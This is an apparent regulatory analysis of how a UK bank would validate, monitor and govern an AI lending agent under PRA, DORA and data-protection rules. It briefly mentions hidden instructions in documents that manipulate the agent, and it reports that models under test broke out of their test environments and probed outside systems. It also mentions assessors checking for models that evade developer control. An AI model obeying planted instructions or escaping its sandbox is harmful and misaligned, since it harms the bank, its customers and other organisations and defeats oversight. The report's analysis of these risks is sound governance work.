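Validation starts with conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design suits its purpose. For the credit-scoring model, a validator can ask why each variable is included and check the mathematics. For the agent, the validator can review the order of the steps, the written instructions and the choice of tools. This review would catch an instruction to compare income with spending that came with no guidance on irregular income, but it would not reveal how the language model weighs one sentence in a customer's file against another.

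Tools that explain models are of limited help here. Common ones such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a result. The PRA warned in its October slides that these tools assume the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true, and that their results are likely to mislead. That warning concerned ordinary machine learning, where inputs are at least separate columns in a table. A language model can also write out its reasoning, and one Consortium member thought tracking this reasoning could be useful. It could help a validator find mistakes, but it does not always match how the model produced the answer.

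The bank may do better to give the language model less to decide. Ordinary code could calculate whether the customer can afford the new limit, while the language model gathers documents, spots contradictions and drafts the letter. A validator could check that code line by line. The PRA says in the slides that simpler techniques may be more suitable where AI improves performance only slightly.

Validators then examine the data used to build the model. The PRA expects it to suit the intended use, represent the bank's customers and be free of inappropriate bias. For a bought model, the PRA expects the bank to do three things:

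- satisfy itself that the model has had validation to the bank's own standards;
- verify the relevance of the supplier's data and assumptions;
- validate its own use of the model and monitor the results with its own outcomes.

The bank can do the last of these. It probably cannot fully do the first two for a language model, because the supplier will not disclose all the training data. Audit rights in the contract might help, but they are unlikely to give the bank access to the training data of a model sold to thousands of companies.

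SS1/23 offers a partial workaround. Where development data does not represent the bank's customers, the PRA expects the bank to assess the effect, tell the model's users and reflect the uncertainty in the model's tier. The bank could treat unknown development data the same way, by recording the gap and compensating with more testing and tighter limits. This reading seems fair but stretches the text, and a strict supervisor could say that the bank had not met the expectation on supplier data.

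The PRA observed that firms often test models on clean, carefully prepared data and then use them in noisy or hostile conditions. A realistic test set from the bank would include blurred payslips, joint accounts, contradictory income figures and documents containing text meant to manipulate the lending agent.

### Comparing decisions with what happened later

Outcome analysis is the strongest part of validation for an ordinary credit model. If the model predicts that 3% of a group will default and 3.1% do, the bank has good evidence that the model works. Outcome analysis is harder for the agent. Suppose that each month it approves 30,000 requests for extra credit, declines 15,000 and refers 5,000 to staff. The bank can follow the approved customers for a year and count how many fall into arrears, but it never finds out whether the declined customers would have repaid.

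Lenders had this problem long before AI, and some of their solutions also apply to agents. The bank could have experienced staff re-decide a random sample of the declined requests without seeing the agent's answers. The results need careful interpretation because staff also disagree with each other. Suppose two staff members agree on 460 of 500 cases, and the agent agrees with one of them on 455. The agent then agrees with staff about as often as they agree with each other, though all three could be wrong about the same customers.

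Even after allowing for the economy, it is also hard to tell whether arrears among approved customers come from the credit-scoring model or the language model. The PRA suggests comparing a model with a challenger, an alternative that does the same job. Here the obvious challenger is the existing scoring model plus a simple affordability rule, run on the same requests. If the challenger's decisions are just as good, the bank should ask why it needs a language model to make them.

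Some of the agent's choices have no outcome to measure, such as which documents to open, when to stop looking and which cases to refer. Validators can only compare a sample of these choices with the bank's policy. This is closer to how a bank checks its staff's work than to how it checks a statistical model.

### When the same request gets different answers

Sensitivity tests show how much a result moves when an input changes. With the scoring model, a validator can raise the customer's income by £1,000 at a time and see how the score changes. The same test works on the agent, but the validator should also change things that ought to make no difference, such as the order of the documents or the customer's spelling. It is a serious finding if a spelling mistake turns an approval into a refusal.

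The agent may also give different answers to the same request. If it approves a request 97 times out of 100, a validator who tests it once will probably see an approval and miss the inconsistency. Repeated trials would reveal it, but rarer inconsistencies take more trials to find. Most language models have a setting that reduces randomness but does not always remove it. Even with that setting, two customers who describe the same finances in different words could get different answers.

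SS1/23 does not prohibit models like this, but the PRA treats results that are hard to reproduce as a reason to rate a model as riskier. It also expects documentation detailed enough for an outside expert to replicate the model's results, and the bank may not be able to provide that for every answer. A validator could reasonably aim to reproduce the 97% approval rate instead, but SS1/23 does not settle whether that would be enough.

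Deciding where the tests should stop is also difficult. The PRA wants firms to know a model's operating boundaries, meaning the range of data used to estimate it, because results outside that range are less reliable. The boundary is obvious for a scoring model built on incomes between £10,000 and £150,000. But a bank does not know the range of text used to build a language model it has bought, and nobody has a good way to measure whether a customer's letter falls outside that range. The bank can use its judgement to set its own boundaries, for example by sending every request that involves a foreign-language document to staff.

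### Limits, monitoring and what counts as a change

An agent fits SS1/23's expectations on limits on use best. When validators find a serious weakness, the PRA expects the firm to consider allowing the model only under strict controls or banning it for particular purposes. The bank can build such restrictions into the agent's permissions, as it has with the £10,000 ceiling. If tests showed that the agent made poor decisions for self-employed customers, the bank could send all of those requests to staff and let the agent handle the rest.

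Regulators have become less confident in human review, a safeguard many banks would add. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, thought it more important to keep overall accountability. A validator should therefore test the reviewers' performance before counting their review as a safeguard.

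After launch, monitoring has to show that the agent still performs as it did in testing. The PRA told firms in October 2025 that checking every six months may be too slow for AI models that can adjust themselves. It had found that firms' policies generally set no numerical expectations for monitoring. It suggested clear, measurable triggers for revalidating a model. For the lending agent, a trigger might be a change of more than three percentage points in the weekly approval rate. The PRA also suggested approving a fallback in advance, because performance can collapse too quickly for the model to be repaired. The bank could go back to the scoring model and its staff.

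Whether the bank revalidates the agent depends on what the bank counts as a change. SS1/23 leaves firms to write their own criteria for materiality, and the table shows one sensible set for the lending agent.

| Change | Material? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's new version of the language model | Yes | Repeat all the tests, running the old and new versions side by side |
| New instructions on how to assess affordability | Yes | Repeat the tests of lending decisions |
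| A new tool that lets the agent close accounts | Yes, because the purpose is different | Seek fresh approval |
| A ceiling of £15,000 instead of £10,000 | Yes, although the language model is the same | Test larger requests and review the possible losses |
| A small wording change in letters to customers | Probably not | Record it and review the total each quarter |

The last row matters more than it seems because twenty harmless edits to an agent's instructions could add up to a different agent. The PRA advises firms to track small changes so that a model does not drift without review. Memory can also change an agent over time. The example agent remembers only the current case, but one that carried lessons from one customer to the next would probably count as what the PRA calls a dynamic model, which changes by itself in response to new inputs.

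The changes that are hardest to manage come from suppliers. At the February meeting, Consortium members said that firms may have little control over updates, which often come at short notice. The bank should choose a supplier that offers fixed, dated versions of its model. It could also run the same few hundred test requests every night. If the answers shift by more than normal variation and the bank has changed nothing, the supplier has probably changed something.

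The PRA expects firms to compare results from before and after a material change with what actually happened. Even with good notice of a change, the bank would struggle to do this in time, because arrears take about a year to show and the supplier may have replaced the language model by then. The bank would then have solid evidence only about an agent it no longer used, and would have to rely on test results for the current one.

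### Do the existing principles stretch far enough?

The Bank of England thinks the principles are a good foundation. In the letter *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the Treasury Committee's charge of a wait-and-see approach. She wrote that SS1/23 applies whatever the technology, that the PRA had deliberately included factors relevant to AI, and that the Bank intended to build on SS1/23 during 2026 using good practice seen at firms. The same month, the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) amended one paragraph of SS1/23, on permission for internal capital models, and did not change the text on AI.

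Breeden cited support from industry, and the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) confirms it. Several participants in the Bank's three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025 called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. Regulated firms have an interest in saying so, but the principles do have advantages for agents, because their definition of a model is broad, the board sets the tolerance for errors, and the depth of validation can vary with the risk.

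At the same meetings, several participants said their traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. They thought risk managers could no longer concentrate on how a model turns inputs into outputs, and should put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails for the whole system. On this view, a fixed model is the wrong thing to validate because so much depends on the rest of the agent.

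The volume of work supports their case. A bank with 40 agents that each change materially once a month would face 480 revalidations a year. Many banks are not ready for a workload close to that. Oliver Wyman (2025), a consultancy, brought together heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies and reported gaps in the firms' inventories, monitoring and validation of AI.

The critics' objections hold for the usual validation routine but mostly not for the principles in SS1/23, which already include monitoring, limits on use and outcome analysis. A bank can put more weight on these without waiting for new guidance, but it can't solve the problem of undisclosed training data by reorganising its own work. The PRA could help most by explaining what a bank should do when a supplier will not provide enough information to validate its model, including when the bank should decline to use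 it.

### The American and Singaporean alternatives

US regulators have excluded AI agents from their model risk guidance. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the guidance known as SR 11-7. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. An American bank with the same lending agent would apply the guidance to its credit-scoring model but not to the agent.

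The agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted an assessment of whether existing guidance was "fit for the future".

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026), which takes its title from the US government's new name for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, so it is weaker than SS1/23 as a standard, but it suits agents better. The OCC suggests classifying risk by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it. A simple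 agent that can start transactions may therefore rank as riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

Singapore has gone further towards dedicated guidance. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, including insurers, that explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, complexity and how far the firm relies on it. Much of this resembles SS1/23, but the guidelines would apply whether or not an agent counts as a model.

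The OCC's approach to classification would also help with a complaint from the Consortium's June meeting. Members said that generative AI systems often end up in the high-risk category under SS1/23, which leaves little room for lighter controls, and one member questioned whether complexity alone should decide the category. A UK bank already has some freedom here, because the PRA's materiality rating takes account of how many customers a model affects and how important it is to business decisions. The lending agent would stay in the top tier, but an agent that summarised internal meetings could reasonably move down.

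## What must a firm prove about resilience and about its AI suppliers?

A bank must be able to show that its important services would continue, or recover in time, if an AI agent or its underlying model stopped working. UK rules let the bank choose much of the evidence, while the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also prescribes registers, incident reports and contract terms. Both hold the bank responsible even when the failure starts at its supplier. Even a well-validated model can become unavailable, as the two most advanced models from the US developer Anthropic did in June 2026.

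### Services, tolerances and tests in the UK

The FCA and the PRA brought in their operational resilience rules in March 2022 and gave firms until March 2025 to comply in full. The rules cover banks, insurers and the larger investment firms, among others. A firm begins by listing its important business services, meaning those whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the firm's soundness or the wider financial system. It then has four more things to do:

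1. Set an impact tolerance for each service, which is the most disruption the firm could accept, expressed at least partly as a length of time.
2. Map the people, processes, technology, premises and information that the service depends on, including those of suppliers.
3. Test whether the service would stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios.
4. Record the results, the weaknesses and the plans for fixing them in a self-assessment document, which the board approves.

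Firms must give the regulators their self-assessment on request, but do not submit it routinely. The FCA also requires firms to keep each version for six years.

An agent appears in this document only as one of the technologies on a map, because it is not itself a business service. The bank has to judge whether the service that uses the agent is important. A customer who waits a week for a higher credit limit is usually just inconvenienced, so the bank could reasonably leave limit requests off its list of important services. That judgement might change if the same language model also helped staff to spot fraud or dealt with customers who had lost their cards. A bank that maps each service separately may not notice that one model supplier supports all of them.

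Suppose the bank does treat card lending as important, and sets its tolerance at a three-day wait for a decision on a limit request. The bank can easily measure that wait, but the lending agent can also fail without causing one. If it misread every customer's income, it would still answer in seconds and the service would look healthy. The FCA expects scenario tests to cover corrupted data as well as the loss of a supplier, so the bank has good reason to test for this failure too. Its engineers could feed wrong income figures into a copy of the system and time how long the monitoring team takes to notice.

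### The evidence DORA requires

DORA has applied to most EU financial firms since January 2025. It binds the bank's EU subsidiary but not the UK parent. It refers to "critical or important functions" instead of important business services. These are functions whose disruption would materially impair a firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the terms of its licence.

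| Evidence | What the subsidiary must do |
|---|---|
| Register of contracts | List every contract for technology services, marking those that support critical or important functions |
| Incident reports | Send a first notification within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, an intermediate report within 72 hours of the notification, and a final report within a month of that |
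| Resilience tests | Test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year; some firms must also arrange simulated attacks on live systems, normally every three years |
| Contract terms | Secure agreed service levels, help during incidents, audit rights and rights to terminate |
| Exit plan | Document and test a way to leave the supplier without disrupting the function |

Since the UK parent runs the agent for both companies, the subsidiary would register the parent as the direct provider. For a critical function, it would also list the important subcontractors, which are the model supplier and probably the cloud company that hosts the model. The authorities collect these registers every year and use them to identify which suppliers the whole sector depends on.

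Audit rights are easier to write into a contract than to use. For critical functions, DORA requires the contract to give the firm and its supervisors unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. Several customers can share one audit, and if an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. An AI developer with thousands of business customers will presumably prefer those options to a separate audit by each bank. Auditors could check the supplier's backups and security, but they would be unlikely to discover why the model misread a payslip.

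The PRA's supervisory statement on outsourcing, SS2/21, sets similar expectations for the UK parent's contracts and exit plans. The UK regulators also moved towards DORA's style of reporting in December 2024, when they consulted on standard incident reports and a register of firms' material suppliers.

### Thirty hours without the model

Suppose the model supplier's service fails at 9am on a Tuesday and returns at 3pm on Wednesday. The bank receives about 1,670 limit requests a day and the agent normally decides 1,500 of them, so during the outage nearly 1,900 requests arrive that it would have decided. Staff decide a few hundred of these, and the agent clears the rest by the evening once the model returns. No customer has waited two days, so the UK bank has stayed within its tolerance. It should compare the outage with its scenario tests and correct the self-assessment if the tests were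 too optimistic. The bank may also need to tell the FCA and the PRA, depending on how serious the outage was.

The subsidiary has more to do. Leaving aside malicious intrusions, an incident is major under DORA if it affects critical services and meets at least two of a set of thresholds. One threshold is more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical or important function, and this outage easily exceeds it. Another is that the incident affects more than 10% of the customers who use the service. The outage affected almost everyone who applied that day if the service is defined as limit requests, but only a tiny share of customers if it is defined as credit cards in general. The subsidiary should define the service in advance, because a definition chosen during an outage would look self-serving.

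If the subsidiary classifies the incident as major at 1pm on Tuesday, it must notify its supervisor by 5pm that day and send the intermediate report by 5pm on Friday. The final report has to explain the root cause, which only the supplier knows, so the subsidiary depends on the contract term that obliges the supplier to help during incidents. It would be sensible to ask before signing how soon, and in how much detail, the supplier explains its outages to customers.

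### When the supplier withdraws the model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Banks had often planned for a supplier's bankruptcy or a failed data centre. In this case, a government stopped a solvent supplier with working computers from offering its product.

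A withdrawal of that length would disrupt the lending agent's work far more than the outage would. If staff could decide 250 more requests a day than usual, the queue would still grow by 1,250 a day. Even if staff took the oldest requests first, the last of the first day's customers would wait until the end of the sixth day for an answer, well outside the tolerance. After 19 days, 23,750 requests would be waiting.

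The bank has several possible fallbacks, and they protect it against different events:

- **An older model from the same supplier.** This would probably have worked in June, since the order covered only the two most advanced models. It would not help if the supplier's whole service failed.
- **Another supplier's model.** This covers both events, unless the two suppliers share a cloud host. But the bank would have to validate the second model beforehand and retest whenever either one changed.
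- **An open-weight model on the bank's own computers.** No supplier can switch off a copy that the bank already holds. The bank would have to run and secure it, and the best of these models are some months behind the leading ones.
- **The existing credit-scoring model with a simple affordability rule.** This needs no language model. It can't read payslips or letters, so more cases would go to staff.

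The last option looks best for limit requests, because a bank that follows the PRA's advice on fallbacks and challengers will already have built most of it. A bank whose agent does work that needs a language model, such as summarising long complaints, would have to pay for one of the other options or accept a slower service.

To prove that the fallback works, the bank could turn the language model off for one morning a year, process real requests without it, and record how many went to staff and how long customers waited. The record would serve as evidence of a scenario test in the UK and of a tested exit plan under DORA.

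The contract provides much less protection. For critical functions, DORA requires an exit arrangement with an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service. This helps when a supplier retires an old model on its own schedule. But a supplier under a government order may be unable to keep providing the service, and the subsidiary's queue would then grow even though it had a legal claim.

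### Attackers' models and the firm's own agents

EU authorities published a good deal about AI and resilience in the summer of 2026, mostly about attacks on banks by people using frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. A bank would face this risk even if it used no AI. The risk that the bank's own agent makes bad decisions or exceeds its authority is separate and mostly requires separate evidence.

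The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its announcement, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The formal warning, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board on systemic cyber risks* (2026), is dated 25 June and was published on 7 July. The ESRB's main argument is that frontier models leave less time to fix software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software often gives the maker a standard period, usually 90 days, to fix it before making it public. Experts used to need days or weeks to write a program that exploits a flaw, but frontier models can do it in minutes or hours. They are also likely to find many more flaws. A bank could then face so many urgent fixes that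 it must either install them without proper testing and risk an outage, or remain exposed while it tests them.

Claudia Buch, who chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank, had already written to the largest banks. According to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI*, she gave them until the end of October to submit action plans and asked them to verify that their supplier management was fit for current conditions. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) endorsed the warning the day it was published and said they were working with national supervisors to clarify what they expected of firms (ESAs, 2026).

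The ESAs followed with a joint statement on 31 July, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). It adds no requirements to DORA. Its annex gives illustrative measures for prevention, detection and management, such as faster software fixes, continuous monitoring and protected backups. Firms should choose among them according to their size and risk.

Most of these measures would tell a supervisor nothing about the lending agent's judgement. A bank could install every fix within an hour and restore its backups perfectly while the agent lent to people who could not repay. Four of them do help with both risks:

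- an inventory that includes AI components as well as ordinary software;
- access rights limited to what each system needs;
- logs detailed enough to reveal unusual behaviour;
- a record of dependencies on suppliers and shared software.

The inventory may be the hardest of these to complete. The ESRB observed that firms struggle to know where they have deployed AI, because it is used in customer interfaces, internal agents, business processes and connections with third parties. The ESAs also want firms to review their risk appetite (the amount of risk the board has agreed to take) so that it reflects both their own use of frontier models and their indirect exposure to them. The subsidiary might set one limit on how many days a serious flaw can stay unfixed and another on the agent's errors.

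The two risks combine when someone attacks a bank through its agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads. Agents can also endanger other organisations. Pinsent Masons reported that models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken out of their test environments and probed other organisations' systems over the internet. A bank whose agent did that would have to answer for the agent's actions as well as for the bank's own security.

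The UK authorities have given similar advice on attacks. Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* notes that in May the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury jointly urged firms to strengthen their defences against frontier AI. As with the EU statement, a bank that can show it followed this advice has evidence about its defences, but only a little about its agents.

### Which suppliers do regulators oversee directly?

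No single bank can make a large AI developer more reliable, and many banks may depend on the same one. Regulators in the UK and the EU can oversee such suppliers directly, but so far neither the UK nor the EU has designated a company for this oversight whose main business is developing AI models.

In the UK, the Treasury designates critical third parties, usually on the regulators' recommendation. It can designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system, as the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* explains. The first four were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and oversight began on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Further designations are likely under a rolling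 programme, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

The Treasury Committee had recommended that the major AI and cloud providers be on the UK's list of critical third parties by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury has dealt with the cloud part. Wraight (2026) still counted only the original four on the list in late November, in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

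In the EU, the ESAs designate and oversee critical providers under DORA. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the big cloud providers but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The ESAs must update the list every year. They have asked some designated providers how they handle the risks of frontier models, and plan to take those risks into account in their 2027 examinations. Mondaq's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* advises firms to assess how much they depend on the designated companies.

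The gap is smaller than it appears from the lists, because Google also develops AI models and all three of the largest cloud companies sell access to them. UK oversight will cover those AI services only if the regulators treat them as systemic. The argument for designating a model developer depends on how easily banks could replace it. A bank can switch models faster than it can move its records to another cloud, and few banks yet let agents act alone on anything urgent, so regulators are probably right to start with the cloud companies. The case for starting there will weaken as agents take over payments and customer service, particularly if most banks rely on the same two or three models for both their main model and their fallback.

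Designation would not relieve the bank of its own obligations. UK rules forbid a designated company to imply that the regulators have approved or endorsed it, and Wraight notes that firms remain responsible for due diligence and contingency planning. The subsidiary could not answer a question about the lending agent by citing the ESAs' examination of its cloud provider.

### What certificates, system cards and assessors prove

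A bank that can't inspect a supplier itself will usually collect documents from people who have inspected it. The table lists the four kinds it is most likely to receive from an AI supplier.

| Document | Who attests to what | Who gets it | What the bank still has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body confirms that an organisation has a management system for AI, with policies, risk assessments and internal audits | Anyone the supplier shows it to | That the model does the bank's task well |
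| SOC 2 report | An accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, areas such as availability and privacy | Customers, usually in confidence | That the bank's own settings are secure and the agent's decisions are sound |
| System card | The developer describes its tests of a model's abilities and risks, sometimes adding outsiders' results | The public | How the model behaves with the bank's instructions, tools and customers |
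| Embedded assessor's report | An independent organisation describes what it found while working inside a developer | The public, after any redactions | That the supplier's service is reliable and suits lending |

The SOC 2 report is the most useful of the four for resilience, provided the bank reads it. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. If the supplier left availability out of the scope, the report contains little about outages. Many suppliers also exclude their cloud host, which has its own report. Most reports list controls that the bank, as the customer, must operate itself, such as removing access for staff who leave.

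An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about how an organisation manages its AI. Auditors check that a process for assessing risks exists and that people follow it, but the standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy for models. The certificate may cover only some of the supplier's products, so the bank should check its scope. The bank could also seek its own certification, which might help a senior manager show that the bank took governance seriously, but the supervisor would still want to see the agent's error rate.

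System cards are most useful for deciding what to test. If a card reports that the model sometimes invents figures when a document is hard to read, the bank should put blurred payslips near the top of its own test list. The developer chooses most of the tests and has a product to sell, although many developers report failures frankly in their cards. Each card describes one version of the model, so the bank needs to check that it is running that version.

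Embedded assessors are the newest of the four. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

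These assessors can see far more than a bank's auditors will, and their reports should make it harder for a developer to hide a serious problem. They focus on the dangers of very capable models, such as a model that evades its developer's control. An unfavourable report would be a strong reason for a bank to reconsider its supplier, but a favourable one would be weak evidence about credit limits, because nobody asked the assessors to examine lending and they owe the bank no duty.

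Regulators accept documents like these as part of a firm's evidence, but not as a substitute for its own checks. In SS2/21, the PRA tells firms not to assume that having a certificate or report is enough for a material outsourcing. The technical standards under DORA bar firms from relying solely on such documents over time for services that support critical or important functions. Both positions predate the current generation of agents and are consistent with the PRA's case against Carlos Abarca, who had relied on a supplier's letter.

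The FCA repeated the point for AI in October 2026, when it warned about "overreliance" on AI providers alongside its examples of good and poor practice, O'Hanlon reported. The Bank of England's survey suggests why the FCA was concerned. Wraight reports that only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the third-party AI systems they used, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. The most common governance difficulty, named by 54%, was applying model risk principles to suppliers' models.

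Firms can fairly complain that suppliers withhold information, and the FCA has acknowledged part of the problem. After talking to about 140 firms in 2025, the FCA said it was a "challenge" to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fits a firm's own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). It set no new expectations alongside that finding.

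WilmerHale says the enforcement risk falls on firms that cannot produce evidence that they tested, validated or oversaw their deployment of a third-party model. A bank can produce much of this evidence without the supplier's confidential information. If the bank still cannot prove an important claim because the supplier withholds information, it can limit what the agent may do or buy from another supplier.

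## When does an agent make an automated decision, and what proves that a human was involved?

An agent makes an automated decision when it settles something important about a person and nobody with the power to change the result properly considers the case first. The lending agent approves or declines about 45,000 requests a month without staff, and each of these counts as an automated decision. Data protection law permits these decisions under conditions that are stricter for the bank's EU subsidiary than for its UK parent. If the bank says its staff make the decisions, it has to be able to prove it. Experiments on how people review a machine's answers suggest that this is harder than most firms assume.

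### The EU and UK rules

The EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The UK kept a copy after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change is not retroactive, so the old rule still governs a refusal from January 2026.

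| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A ban, with exceptions | Permission, with safeguards |
| Decisions covered | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | The same |
| Meaning of "solely" automated | Not defined in the article; regulators' guidelines say human involvement must be meaningful | No meaningful human involvement in taking the decision |
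| Grounds the firm needs | Necessity for a contract, authorisation by law, or explicit consent | Any ordinary lawful basis except "recognised legitimate interest", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes |
| Sensitive data, such as health | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Explicit consent for all the data used, or a contract or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest |
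| Safeguards for the customer | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | The same, plus information about each decision |

Automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example of a significant decision under both rules. Raising the limit on an existing card matters less, but it still affects the customer's finances. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives a similar example in which a bank profiles a customer's spending and repayments and automatically decides whether to offer a higher limit. The ICO concludes that this decision involved no meaningful human involvement.

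Approvals can be significant too, because a limit that someone can't afford may do more damage than a refusal. The ICO says an organisation should apply the safeguards to all its decisions unless it can confidently tell which people are significantly affected. The bank probably can't do this, so it should treat all 45,000 as automated decisions.

The subsidiary's main difficulty is finding a legal ground for automating the decision. It may struggle to argue that an automated decision is necessary for the credit contract, because EU regulators have read "necessary" narrowly and staff could decide the requests instead. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would let a firm rely on the contract ground even if a person could have taken the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described the existing Article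 22 as the law in mid-October 2026. The subsidiary should plan on that basis, perhaps by asking customers for explicit consent and having staff decide the requests of those who refuse.

The restriction on sensitive data could apply to the UK parent even if the bank leaves health off the scoring model's inputs, because the agent also reads case files and bank statements, where it may find a note about a customer's cancer treatment. If the note plays any part in a refusal, the decision is partly based on health data and the bank would need to meet one of the narrow conditions in the table. It would be safer to remove such notes before the agent sees the file, or to send those customers' cases to staff.

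### What the European court has added

Two rulings on credit by the Court of Justice of the European Union affect what counts as a decision and how much the firm must explain.

A bank refused someone a loan after receiving their credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

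The ruling matters to the subsidiary because its UK parent runs the scoring model and the agent. If the subsidiary's staff sign whatever the parent sends back, their signatures are unlikely to take the decision outside Article 22. UK courts do not have to follow the ruling, but Article 22A takes a similar approach. It requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

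The other ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court said the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Handing over a formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. Rijo notes that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim to the authority or court, and cannot simply refuse to answer. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

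The UK bank must also explain each automated decision, whether or not the customer asks. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO says a person refused a loan might need to know what data the system used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. A letter saying "you did not meet our lending criteria" would not meet this requirement. A much better explanation would be "We used your last three months of statements and calculated that you have £300 a month to spare, and we require £500", which the customer could check.

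### What the ICO means by meaningful involvement

Under the ICO's draft, a person who is meaningfully involved in a decision should:

- review it at a point where the review can affect the result;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind it.

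The person must be involved before the decision takes effect, and should be involved in every decision. Designing the system does not count, because that happens long before any customer applies. Typing in the data does not count either. The organisation should also keep a record of how the person was involved.

Spot checks are not enough to prove human involvement, because the decisions that nobody checks have none. This could easily confuse a bank that deals with several regulators, since the same checks can be useful evidence for the others. If staff re-decide a random 500 of the agent's 15,000 refusals each month, the bank gets good evidence of the agent's accuracy for the PRA and of customers' outcomes for the FCA, but for the ICO the other 14,500 refusals are still solely automated.

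None of these criteria is final. The ICO consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and ADM as forthcoming. The finished guidance will inform a statutory code of practice that the ICO plans to develop, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The main ideas will probably survive because they are old; the ICO was already saying in 2019 that reviewers need the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation. Ministers could still change the criteria, since Article 22D lets them define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

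### Employers who thought people were deciding

The best evidence that firms fail to recognise solely automated decisions comes from recruitment. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and published its findings with the draft guidance, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO found that many of those using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" without realising it.

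The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers believed their software only supported decisions. Hiring managers looked at a dashboard of scores and chose who went through to the next stage. In one case study, the software marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrated on the greens, looked at some of the ambers and glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treated the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person had clicked to reject them.

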